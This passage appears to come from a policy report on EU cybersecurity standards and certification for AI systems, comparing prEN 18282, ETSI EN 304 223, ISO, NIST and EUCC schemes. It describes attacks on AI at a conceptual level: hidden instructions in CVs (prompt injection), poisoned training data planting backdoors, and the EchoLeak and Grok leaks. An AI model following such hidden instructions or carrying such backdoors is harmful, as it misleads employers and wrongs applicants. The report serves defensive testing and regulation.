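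Criteria are objective in a strong sense if two competent examiners with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether a system is secure enough. They are objective in a weak sense if the provider writes them down before the test and an examiner can check whether the system met them. Both companies in the example have objective criteria in the weak sense, although one product is much easier to cheat than the other.

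The draft on risk management uses the phrase in the weak sense. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The same approach may well apply in Clause 9 of the security draft, which has a section connecting risk acceptance to the system's other risk controls. The short section on acceptance criteria also suggests this.

Principle 3 weakens the promise further. "Reasonably attainable" could mean attainable for a leading laboratory or for a start-up with six employees, and the introduction does not specify which. The first reading fits the law better, because the AI Act does not let small providers offer less protection. The provider also judges its own justification, and if it assesses its own compliance, no outsider has to agree before the product goes on sale. The principle's legal weight is unclear, because a standard's introduction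 does not normally contain requirements.

The case for flexibility is still strong. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the AI Act, argues for standards that take account of context. It also reports the JRC's view that the Act's standards should consist of a few requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. A standard written for all sectors can hardly set one pass mark for every high-risk use.

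A fixed list of techniques would also become outdated. Providers might have to keep using a defence after researchers had shown that it did not work, and those who had found a better one could lose the presumption of conformity. Some techniques are also unavailable to some providers. The company in the example cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the original model. Principle 3 would let it instead test the model's behaviour more thoroughly and limit what the model can do, which may protect applicants just as well.

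These arguments support freedom in choosing defences more than freedom in choosing tests. The standard could let providers use any defence but still specify who may carry out the test attacks, what the testers must know and how providers must report the results. Employers could then compare two products even without a common pass mark, which researchers may not know enough to set. Clause 11 may already contain some of these rules, since it has sections on test design and attacker knowledge.

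Even in its weak form, the draft would require more than many providers do now. A company that has never considered data poisoning would have to examine the threat, and an authority could ask to see its reasoning. The company would then find it much harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. The draft is therefore more useful for exposing careless work than for deciding how much security is enough.

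### Since the enquiry

The draft was submitted for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, although CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gives August 2025 as the due date for that stage. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, reported that the working group had approved an earlier version, which went to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. Van der Veer helped contribute OWASP material to it.

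Danish Standards, which runs the working group's secretariat, held an online seminar on 28 May to explain the draft and how to comment on it. Few comments are visible to the public. The British comment page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, showed none in mid-July, and CEN-CENELEC's Lithuanian member showed none in early June, five weeks before its enquiry closed. People may still have objected, since BSI also accepts comments by email, but outsiders cannot tell what the objections were or how the committee has dealt with them.

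Transparency has since become an issue for all the AI standards. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

No result has been published for the vote on the security draft. In early September, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under development, along with those on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. The security standard relies on some of these, especially the one on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the risk management draft had gone to the Commission with a revised scope before its public enquiry.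 If that draft changes again, the committee may have to adjust the security standard to match.

The security standard's planned publication date of 12 January 2027 is plausible. The quality management standard was approved less than five months after its enquiry ended and published the following month. At the same pace, the security standard would be approved in early December 2026 and published in January.

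To meet this date, the committee may have to leave the text largely unchanged and rely on the exceptional measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025, which defer comments to the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes reforms, starting in late 2026, that will also make direct publication the default for other European standards after a positive enquiry. A formal vote will be needed only if the committee agrees to make technical changes that cannot wait for a later revision.

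In the security standard, the short section on generative AI and the loose wording of Principle 3 are the obvious candidates for such changes. Correcting them now could delay publication and leave providers even less time to prepare. If the committee waits for the second edition, many companies will be reluctant to repeat the work a year or two later. A delay of a few weeks to expand the section on generative AI would probably be worthwhile, since prompt injection is among the attacks a hiring system is most likely to face.

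## How do the ETSI standard and international frameworks compare?

ETSI published a security standard for AI in December 2025, five months before CEN-CENELEC's draft went to public enquiry. The standard is free to download. Complying with it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and neither does complying with the international frameworks that companies often cite. Some of those frameworks describe attacks and others assess how an organisation works, but none sets a level of resistance that a model has to reach.

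### A British code becomes a European standard

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, began as British government policy. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on these guidelines. Before publishing it, the government consulted on a plan to write a voluntary code and take it to ETSI, and 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan.

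ETSI issued the text as a technical specification in April 2025, submitted it to the national standards bodies in September and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December, just over ten months after the British code came out. ETSI could move quickly partly because the text already existed and did not have to match the requirements of any law.

Some wording in the ETSI standard shows that it was copied from the code. The standard still explains one of its categories by what developers are expected to do under "the voluntary Code". It also repeats what looks like a drafting error in the code, which defined "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this definition excludes a job applicant rejected by a hiring system.

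### Who has to do what

The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions. For example, under Provision 5.2.4-1.2, part of Principle 8 on documentation, developers who share parts of a model are to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Recipients can recompute the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the files.

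Most duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure or maintain it there. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can belong to several groups. In the earlier example of CV-screening software, the company selling it is a developer, an employer that runs it on its own computers is a system operator, and a recruitment agency that supplies past applications could be a data custodian.

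The AI Act places the security duty in Article 15 on the provider alone. ETSI notes that developers can be providers under the Act, and that system operators can become providers if they change the system. The ETSI standard itself applies to more parties, which could help a small provider. For example, a company that buys access to a language model could write the standard into the contract, and its supplier would then have to provide documentation and security testing.

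A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. An organisation can therefore ignore every "should" and still claim to comply. Of the 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should", and they are unevenly spread:

| Subject | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Protecting assets | 7 | 6 |
| Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 |
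| Monitoring behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| Human responsibility | 5 | 1 |

The standard is thus strictest about records and suppliers and weakest about testing whether attacks work. Developers must test a system's security before release, but using "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems" is only a recommendation, so the company with the CV software could have its own programmers do the testing. Testing again after a major update is also only recommended.

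The provisions on data poisoning realistically assume that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so the duties concern what happens then. Developers must document where they got public training data and how they used it, and should record each web page's address and when they collected it. If somebody later reports that a page contained poisoned text during a certain week, a developer with these records can check whether it copied the page that week.

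The standard also limits what an AI system may do on other systems. Developers and operators must ensure that its permissions are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Nannini and colleagues wanted such a rule for AI agents. The rule's weakness is that Microsoft could have argued that the access exploited in EchoLeak was required for functionality, since an assistant like Copilot is meant to search a company's files. Of the two requirements, only the risk assessment might have led to a different design.

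The introduction to the standard cites indirect prompt injection as a reason for creating it, but no provision names this attack. It falls under the general duty to design and build systems that can cope with attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. That duty covers almost any attack, but it is so broad that developers cannot tell from it when they have done enough.

### How can anyone check compliance?

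*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall's post for the British government department behind the code, describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", but only some of them fit that description. An auditor can easily check whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But the standard doesn't specify the attacker's skill or an acceptable failure rate, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a hiring system withstands attacks if one manipulated CV in fifty gets through.

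ETSI published the standard's requirements before its method for assessing conformity with them. It planned a separate document for the method, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

Several other ETSI documents can help in the meantime:

- TR 104 128 is an implementation guide. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists its worked cases, which include a hospital chatbot, a fraud detection system and a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential case files.
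- TR 104 066 deals with security testing. KIOS's *Certification and evaluation* summarises its three subjects: how to generate test cases, how to decide whether the system passed each one, and when enough testing has been done.
- TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing through updates and retraining.

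For the CV software, a test case under TR 104 066 might be a CV with hidden instructions, and the verdict might depend on whether its score rose by more than five points. The company would also need a rule for when to stop testing, such as after 500 CVs or a month without a new successful attack. However, the guidance in TR 104 066 is not binding in itself, because it is a technical report and, according to ETSI's *Requirements* page, technical reports may not contain requirements.

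ENISA's reviewers noted in 2023 that a system can change after its certificate is issued. Continuous assessment would address this problem, but it is only useful if it measures something worth measuring. For example, a company can check every hour that its filter for hidden text is running and learn nothing about an attack that the filter does not recognise.

ETSI has already written a baseline standard for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart locks, and then a test specification for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which considers the test results comparable. Manufacturers may be able to use such tests to obtain a security label. The same could happen for AI, but it is much easier to test that a device has no default password than to test that an AI system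 resists every possible wording of an instruction.

### A European standard without legal effect under the AI Act

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, though the title "European standard" may suggest that it is. The Commission addressed its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI (2025) states in a report mapping its work to the AI Act that its committee on AI security had not started any work to answer that request.

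The Estonian standards body catalogues ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, with no associated directive or regulation. The entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), lists the AI Act and two requests from the Commission. EN 304 223 also has no annex mapping its clauses to the Act's requirements.

The ETSI standard could gain legal effect indirectly. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a harmonised standard can make another standard part of its own requirements by listing it as a normative reference. JTC 21's security draft lists no normative references. However, experts from ETSI and JTC 21 may attend each other's meetings, so the committee knows the ETSI text well and could still borrow from it.

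ETSI nevertheless describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's security provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. That is fair if it means that the standard gives providers practical help. Until a harmonised standard exists, following a published European standard is better evidence of compliance with Article 15 than following an in-house checklist, but it would not require an authority to presume that the provider complies.

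A provider could follow every provision of the ETSI standard and still fall short of the Act. Under one provision, system operators choose controls by weighing factors including the cost of implementation, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An employer may tolerate twenty undeserved interviews a year, but the Act also protects the applicants who missed out.

### What the other frameworks are for

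ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for information security management. A company that follows it identifies its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and regularly reviews whether they work. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to developing and using AI, and covers effects on people and society as well as security. Certification bodies audit companies against both standards.

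Neither the ETSI standard nor the international frameworks make a company compliant with the AI Act. The European Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, which is why it asked for a new standard. But a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again, because the draft of the new standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex showing how the two standards' clauses correspond.

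ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject of prEN 18282. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, after four years of work, to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so auditors cannot certify compliance with it. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely disregarding insiders. This omission matters for poisoning because employees who label training data need no special skill to mislabel it.

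The US standards agency NIST has three relevant projects. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which it updated in March 2025, is a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a model's life when they occur. It treats predictive and generative AI separately and includes direct and indirect prompt injection. Testers can use it to describe precisely what an attacker in their test knew and could do. It is a reference work and contains no requirements for a company to comply with. The ETSI standard of December 2025 still cites the previous edition.

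NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Organisations can compare their current practice with the outcomes it lists and decide what to improve first. ETSI says it has mapped its own requirements to the profile, which should save work for companies that sell in both Europe and the United States.

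NIST's control overlays go into more detail. US federal agencies protect their systems with controls from a large NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Separating uses is sensible because a chatbot that only writes text needs different limits from an agent that can make payments. The catalogue has a companion volume of assessment procedures, so an assessor could examine the controls one by one.

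Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British standards body, published its AIC4 catalogue in 2021. The catalogue sets criteria for AI services that companies use over the internet and builds on the office's existing catalogue for cloud security. The provider must assess attacks on its service, test the robustness of its models and deal with the weaknesses it finds. An independent auditor then reports on whether the provider's controls are suitably designed or, in a second type of report, whether they also worked over a period of months.

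AIC4 therefore assesses the product more directly than the ISO management standards do. But the auditor mainly checks the provider's controls and evidence, and does not have to attack the model. The catalogue also predates the spread of AI assistants, so a good report under it is little evidence that a system resists prompt injection.

Commercial schemes are appearing as well. In October 2026, the British BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance, and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). A buyer interested in security would have to ask which attacks, if any, the assessors tried.

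The table compares these documents with the draft European standard:

| Document | Object | Attack families | Test methods | Pass criteria | Certification | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | High-risk AI system | The five in Article 15, and a short section on generative AI | Sections on the main attacks and red-team tests | Probably the provider's own | No scheme yet | Presumption of conformity if the Official Journal cites it |
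| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems, and the organisations behind them | Poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality; prompt injection only in the introduction | Testing compulsory, method open | No thresholds | Assessment document in development in January 2026 | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisation | General information security | Management system audit | Requirements for the management system | Yes | None |
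| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | No list of attacks | Management system audit | Requirements for the management system | Yes | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI system, through advice to organisations | At least a dozen, including prompt injection | Advice on detection | None | No | None |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Attacks on models and systems | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, prompt injection | None | None | No | None |
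| NIST Cyber AI Profile (2025 draft) | Organisation | Attacks on AI and attacks using AI | None | The organisation's own targets | No | None |
| NIST control overlays (2025 proposal) | AI system and its operator | Depends on the use | Existing procedures for assessing controls | Partly the organisation's own | No certificate | None |
| German AIC4 (2021) | AI cloud service | Mainly poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks | Provider's tests, which an auditor reviews | Largely the provider's own | Auditor's report instead of a certificate | None |

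A provider could sensibly combine several of these documents. It might use the NIST taxonomy to describe the attackers in its tests, ISO/IEC 27090 to look for threats it has missed, and the ETSI standard to decide what to ask of its suppliers. It would still have to set its own thresholds for passing the tests.

### What a certified management system shows

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) distinguishes between assessing products, processes, management systems and organisations. This distinction determines what an auditor looks at.

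Suppose the company with the CV software applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and picks the records of four releases. For each release, the company had assessed the risks as its procedure required and fixed the problems it found, so the auditor recommends certification. One of the four releases was trained on the 300 doctored records from the recruitment agency. Nobody at the company had noticed them, so they were missing from the paperwork, and the auditor had no reason to run the model. The certificate is correct because the company followed its procedure, even though anyone who claims the fictitious diploma still gets an interview.

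A more diligent auditor would not solve this, because resistance to attack is a property of a particular model in a particular system, and two models from the same process can differ in it. Suppose the company's checks catch nine out of ten poisoned datasets. That may be good by industry standards, and an auditor could rightly approve the process, but the model trained on the tenth dataset still has a backdoor. Somebody has to attack a model to find out how well it resists.

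A certificate may cover only one office or product line, and someone who sees only the logo on a company's website cannot tell. Auditors typically return once a year, while the company may replace its model every month.

The certificate is still useful because it shows that an outsider has found evidence that the company knows which models and data it has, has named people responsible for them, and has a procedure for dealing with problems. These practices make some attacks harder, especially those that depend on poorly controlled access to training data. They also help after an attack, when a company without records may not know which version of a model its customers are using.

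A laboratory test, by contrast, can reveal a great deal about one version of a model but almost nothing about how the company will behave next year. A researcher warned of the flaw in Grok in June 2026, and the chatbot was still leaking data two months later. Testing the model could not have predicted that delay, but an auditor might have predicted it by asking how the company handled such warnings.

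## Could existing EU certification schemes cover AI?

Companies can already submit AI products to the EUCC, the EU's only operating certification scheme for ICT products. The certificate would probably confirm that a product's encryption, passwords and updates are sound, but would not cover attacks that use poisoned data or hidden instructions. Laboratories still lack the AI-specific requirements and test methods to examine these. ENISA has studied how to fill this gap. A certificate that covered such attacks would be valuable to providers because it would carry a presumption of conformity under Article 42 of the AI Act.

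### The 2019 Cybersecurity Act

The EUCC operates under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which made ENISA a permanent agency and created a framework for EU-wide certification. Before that, member states ran their own schemes and did not always accept each other's certificates. Under the Act, the Commission requests a scheme, ENISA drafts it with outside experts, a group of national authorities gives an opinion, and the Commission adopts it as law. Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it, as the research firm Cullen International notes.

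A scheme can offer up to three assurance levels, while Article 15 of the AI Act has no such scale. At "basic", the examiner need only review the technical documentation, and the scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products. A product at "substantial" should withstand attackers with limited skills and resources. The examiner checks it for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether its security functions work. A product at "high" should withstand state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and the examiner must try to break in.

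The framework has produced few schemes. According to the European Commission's evaluation of the framework, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the EUCC took 57 months from initiation to adoption, mainly because of complicated approval procedures. The planned scheme for cloud services, the EUCS, has taken even longer. ENISA published a first draft in 2020, and people have argued about it ever since, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission consults on review of Cybersecurity Act* (2025) describes. Talks stalled over political questions, such as whether cloud providers must keep data in Europe. Cullen International reports that the final draft is still pending.

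An AI scheme could get stuck in the same way, even if the technical work were finished. American companies supply many of the leading models, so member states could easily have the same argument about foreign control.

### An EUCC evaluation, step by step

The EUCC applies the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA. The rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which the Commission has since amended. Suppose the maker of the door lock with a camera applies for a certificate.

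The maker first defines the target of evaluation, which is the product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine. For a lock that uses face recognition, the target might include the electronics, the software and the trained model, but not the servers where the company trains new versions of the model. The certificate or the accompanying report must make clear whether the certification covers the whole product.

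Next, the maker writes a security target, which describes the threats to the lock, the conditions the maker assumes, such as a sturdy door, and the security requirements the maker claims the lock meets. The maker picks most of the requirements from the Common Criteria's catalogues. They include functional requirements for what the lock does, such as letting only the owner add a resident, and assurance requirements for how thoroughly the laboratory checks it. The certification body judges whether the chosen level suits the risks, but the evaluation tests the maker's own claims. If the security target doesn't cover altered faces, a burglar fooling the camera with patterned glasses doesn't make the certificate wrong.

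A protection profile limits this freedom with a ready-made set of requirements for one category of product, such as passport chips or payment terminals. Only a public body or a specially approved certification body may certify a profile. None of the profiles listed in the 2024 regulation is for AI products. ENISA explains that a maker may write a security target without a profile, so two locks could carry the same EUCC mark for meeting quite different security requirements.

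The laboratory receives the maker's documentation and, where necessary, the source code. It tests the security functions and then looks for ways to defeat them. This vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN 1 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 lead to a "substantial" certificate, and levels 3 to 5 to a "high" one. The EUCC has no "basic" level and does not allow self-assessment.

When the evaluators find a possible attack, they calculate its attack potential, meaning the effort it takes. The Common Evaluation Methodology, the handbook to the Common Criteria, has a points table for this. The table below applies it to two attacks from earlier examples, with plausible but invented ratings:

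| Factor | Instructions hidden in a CV | Altered face shown to the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Less than a day: 0 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 12 |

A product fails at every level if an attack with fewer than 10 points succeeds. To pass level 3, it must resist every attack with fewer than 14 points. The limit rises to 20 points for level 4 and 25 for level 5. The CV software would therefore fail at every level if its security target included resistance to hidden instructions. The lock could get a "substantial" certificate but not a "high" one. Scores can also drop suddenly. If the expert posted the altered face online with directions for using it, a layman could repeat the attack in minutes,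 and the attack's score would fall close to zero.

Levels 4 and 5 are normally open only to products with their own agreed evaluation method, mainly smart cards and hardware in a protective casing. National authorities can approve exceptions, but for now an AI product could hardly get beyond level 3.

If the laboratory has no objections, a separate certification body reviews its findings and issues the certificate, which is normally valid for no more than five years. The maker must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse them and propose remedies. National authorities check a sample of at least 4 per cent of certificates each year. The certification body can suspend a certificate, at first for up to 42 days. It must withdraw the certificate if attackers of the assumed strength could exploit a vulnerability that cannot be remedied.

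The withdrawal rule is a problem for AI systems because prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A company that promised to resist all hidden instructions could lose its certificate over a weakness that its competitors share, so it would do better to promise less. The rule is still right, because without it, buyers would keep trusting a certificate for a product that anyone could manipulate.

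### ENISA's study of AI certification

ENISA approached AI certification through individual use cases. Its *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), a presentation at an ETSI conference, describes one. A private clinic buys access to a cloud platform and trains a model there on patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass. The resulting tool detects osteoporosis, and the clinic sells it to other clinics. The tool could count as a medical device that needs third-party assessment, and it would also fall under the AI Act, though in principle the platform would not.

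ENISA gives the EUCS as the certification option for this case. It lists retraining, the supply chain, and the overlap between the AI Act and sectoral law as difficulties. An EUCS certificate would not address much of the risk, because it would cover only the cloud service. If someone at the clinic tampered with the X-rays before uploading them, the tool could miss cases of osteoporosis even though the platform had worked as certified.

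The team assessed risks by adapting a method that ENISA had developed for whole sectors. It took AI threats such as data poisoning and model inversion from ISO/IEC 27090, which was then a draft, and ordinary IT threats from an older standard. It estimated consequences, likelihood and attack potential. Since EUCC laboratories also use attack potential, such an analysis could help a provider choose an assurance level.

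*AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) presented preliminary results for ENISA in January 2025. According to these results, the EUCC would need "extended components", which are requirements that are not in the Common Criteria's catalogues, and protection profiles that apply them to particular kinds of product. For example, an extended functional component could require a face-recognition lock to reject altered faces. An extended assurance component could require the laboratory to poison a copy of the training data and test whether the maker's checks detect it. The EUCS would need extension profiles with AI-specific controls for cloud services.

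Pascu also called for evaluation standards for machine learning, organisational standards that cover AI threats, and guidelines for assessing the risks of particular systems. The evaluation standards seem the most urgent, because a requirement to reject altered faces means little if one laboratory tests ten of them and another tests ten thousand.

ENISA planned to publish the full study in the first quarter of 2025 and then consult the public on it. In August 2026, ENISA's *Reports & Analysis* page on certification listed six publications, none about AI. The study may have appeared elsewhere, but outsiders know its results mainly from two sets of slides, which include little of the reasoning. Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, not a full scheme. Work on a scheme would normally start with a request from the Commission, and it is unclear whether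 the Commission has made one.

### Retraining after certification

Anyone who cites an EUCC certificate when selling a product must ensure that the product is "strictly identical" to the certified one. Retraining can change every parameter in a model, so a product with a retrained model is no longer identical to the one the laboratory examined.

Under the EUCC's procedure for such changes, the certificate holder reports the change and its effect on security, and the certification body decides whether it is minor or major. After a minor change, the body issues a new certificate that expires no later than the old one. A major change requires a new evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

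A December 2025 amendment defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance" expressed in the certificate (European Commission, 2025). According to the amendment's recitals, reproduced on the Norwegian website Europalov, several minor changes can together amount to a major one. Even a bug fix can be major, partly because its effects are unpredictable, as are the effects of retraining an AI model.

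The industry association Eurosmart criticised the draft amendment's definition for covering only negative effects and wanted it to include any significant change, positive or negative. For AI, the broader definition would make little practical difference, since a company can rarely know before testing that retraining has only improved a model.

A maker can avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged while the certificate is valid. That may suit a door lock, but a malware scanner would soon be useless if its model weren't updated to detect new malware.

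The EUCC's rules on patches are more flexible. A maker can have its update procedure certified along with the product. It can then install a fix for a critical vulnerability immediately, as long as it sends the fix to the laboratory within five working days.

The patch rules also allow minor changes that the maker has defined in advance, and a maker could try to get routine retraining accepted on this basis. It might promise to keep the model's design, take new data only from the same sources, and release the new version only if it resists a fixed set of attacks at least as well as the old one. A certification body would have good reason to hesitate, because the fixed tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor planted in the new data. The maker would have to show that it checks the data as carefully as the model.

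Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to certify, because they change with every new example. Pascu lists them as a challenge but offers no specific solution. A certificate could cover the product with learning switched off, or the maker could set strict limits on what the system may learn. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to assess the learning process itself, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

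### Behaviour that nobody can specify in full

Evaluators compare a product with its specification. The maker of a keypad lock can write a complete rule: the door opens only if somebody enters the right code. No one can write such a rule for recognising a resident's face, so the maker of a face-recognition lock trains a model instead. In a demanding evaluation, the laboratory also traces the security requirements through the design documents to the source code, but it can't trace them to a model's learned numbers.

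One solution is to make claims about the software around the model. The security target of the CV software could state that the model cannot open other applicants' files or send emails, whatever instructions a CV contains. A laboratory can check this with ordinary methods, and the claim holds even if an applicant completely controls the model's answers. Under the JRC's reading of the AI Act, measures outside the model can also count towards compliance. Such a certificate would be useful to an employer worried about data theft, but not to a rejected applicant who suspected a rival of cheating.

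The maker can also state how often the model may fail, as makers of biometric products already do.

Laboratories have long tested fingerprint and face recognition without a complete definition of a finger or a face. In 2010, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified a protection profile for detecting fake fingerprints. ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard from 2020, extends the Common Criteria to biometric products. It contains extended components and instructions for evaluators, the kinds of document ENISA found missing for AI. One part covers recognition errors and another covers attacks on the sensor.

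ISO/IEC 30107 covers these attacks, known as presentation attacks, in more detail. The attacker holds something up to the sensor, such as a photo, a mask or an artificial finger. The standard's part on testing defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the number of attacks that the system takes for genuine attempts, divided by the number of attacks.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the number of genuine attempts that the system takes for attacks, divided by the number of genuine attempts.

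Testers report the APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose a laboratory attacks the lock 300 times each with printed photos, phone videos and silicone masks. The lock accepts 3 photos, 6 videos and 45 masks as real faces, so the rates are 1, 2 and 15 per cent. The average is 6 per cent, but a burglar would choose the mask and get past the check after about seven tries. The BPCER matters because a lock that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER but be useless.

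Small tests leave some uncertainty. Even if all 300 masks had failed, the true success rate could be almost 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

ISO/IEC 30107 does not set a pass mark, but a protection profile can set one for a particular use and require a lower error rate for a bank vault than for a gym. A similar profile for CV software could specify several types of attack, such as invisible text and instructions in a file's metadata. The laboratory would report how often each type worked and how many honest CVs the system wrongly flagged.

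The comparison is limited because a mask takes money and skill to make, while a program can write thousands of hidden instructions in an hour, and any applicant can copy one that works. The measured rate would therefore depend heavily on how inventive the laboratory was. Still, an employer would learn more from rates for named types of attack than from a statement that the provider had tested its system suitably.

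### Systems built from certified parts

The EUCC has rules for composite products, which rely on the security functions of another product that already has an EUCC certificate. A typical example is a bank card built on a certified chip. The laboratory that examined the chip shares relevant information with the one examining the card, and the chip maker must tell the card maker about potential vulnerabilities.

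The CV software relies on a language model and perhaps a cloud platform. An EUCS certificate for the platform would not make the software a composite product, because the definition requires an EUCC certificate. The laboratory could still reuse results from another EU scheme if they were relevant and met the EUCC's requirements. Pascu suggests designing products for "dynamic composition", which would combine different kinds of certification. That would probably need new rules on who is responsible for a failure that involves several parts.

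Certified parts can also form an insecure whole. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot's search function and its access rights both worked as intended. Each could have been correctly certified on its own, and the attack would still have succeeded. A laboratory therefore has to attack the complete system, though certificates for the parts can reduce the laboratory's work on conventional functions such as encryption.

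The laboratory also needs every part to stay the same. If a supplier updates its language model, the provider of the CV software can no longer promise that its product is identical to the certified one. The provider could ask the supplier to keep the old version available, but few suppliers are likely to do so for five years.

### The 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would give ENISA 12 months from the Commission's request to deliver a draft scheme. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), says this period would apply "by default", which suggests that some schemes could take longer.

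The deadline would address only part of the delay, because ENISA had a first draft of the cloud scheme in 2020 and the long political dispute came afterwards. The proposal also sets time limits for the national authorities' opinion and for submitting the scheme for adoption, but these limits cannot make governments agree.

Two other changes could matter more for AI. ENISA would get a clear procedure for maintaining existing schemes, which could make it easier to add AI requirements to the EUCC. It could also write technical specifications for schemes to refer to, and these might supply the missing test methods for machine learning. The Commission wants to raise ENISA's budget by 81.5 per cent from its 2025 level, to an average of €49 million a year between 2028 and 2034. The agency would need some of that money to hire specialists, which the Commission's evaluation found it struggled to do.

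The proposal would also allow certificates for an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning how well the whole organisation manages its security. Companies could use them to demonstrate compliance with EU security law, starting with the NIS2 Directive, which covers critical sectors such as energy. The European Commission considered making these certificates compulsory for some organisations but preferred to keep them voluntary, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* (Pingen, 2026) also describes certification as a voluntary way to prove compliance.

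A posture certificate for an AI provider could cover who may change the training data and how quickly staff respond to reported attacks. Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it would reveal little about any particular model. Buyers could also confuse it with a product certificate, especially if both carried an EU label.

The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, adopted its opinion in the spring with 193 votes in favour. On 22 May, the Council's Presidency reported on the member states' discussions in a note (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Parliament's provisional timetable, as reported in April, has the industry committee voting in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening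 cybersecurity framework*, 2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text.

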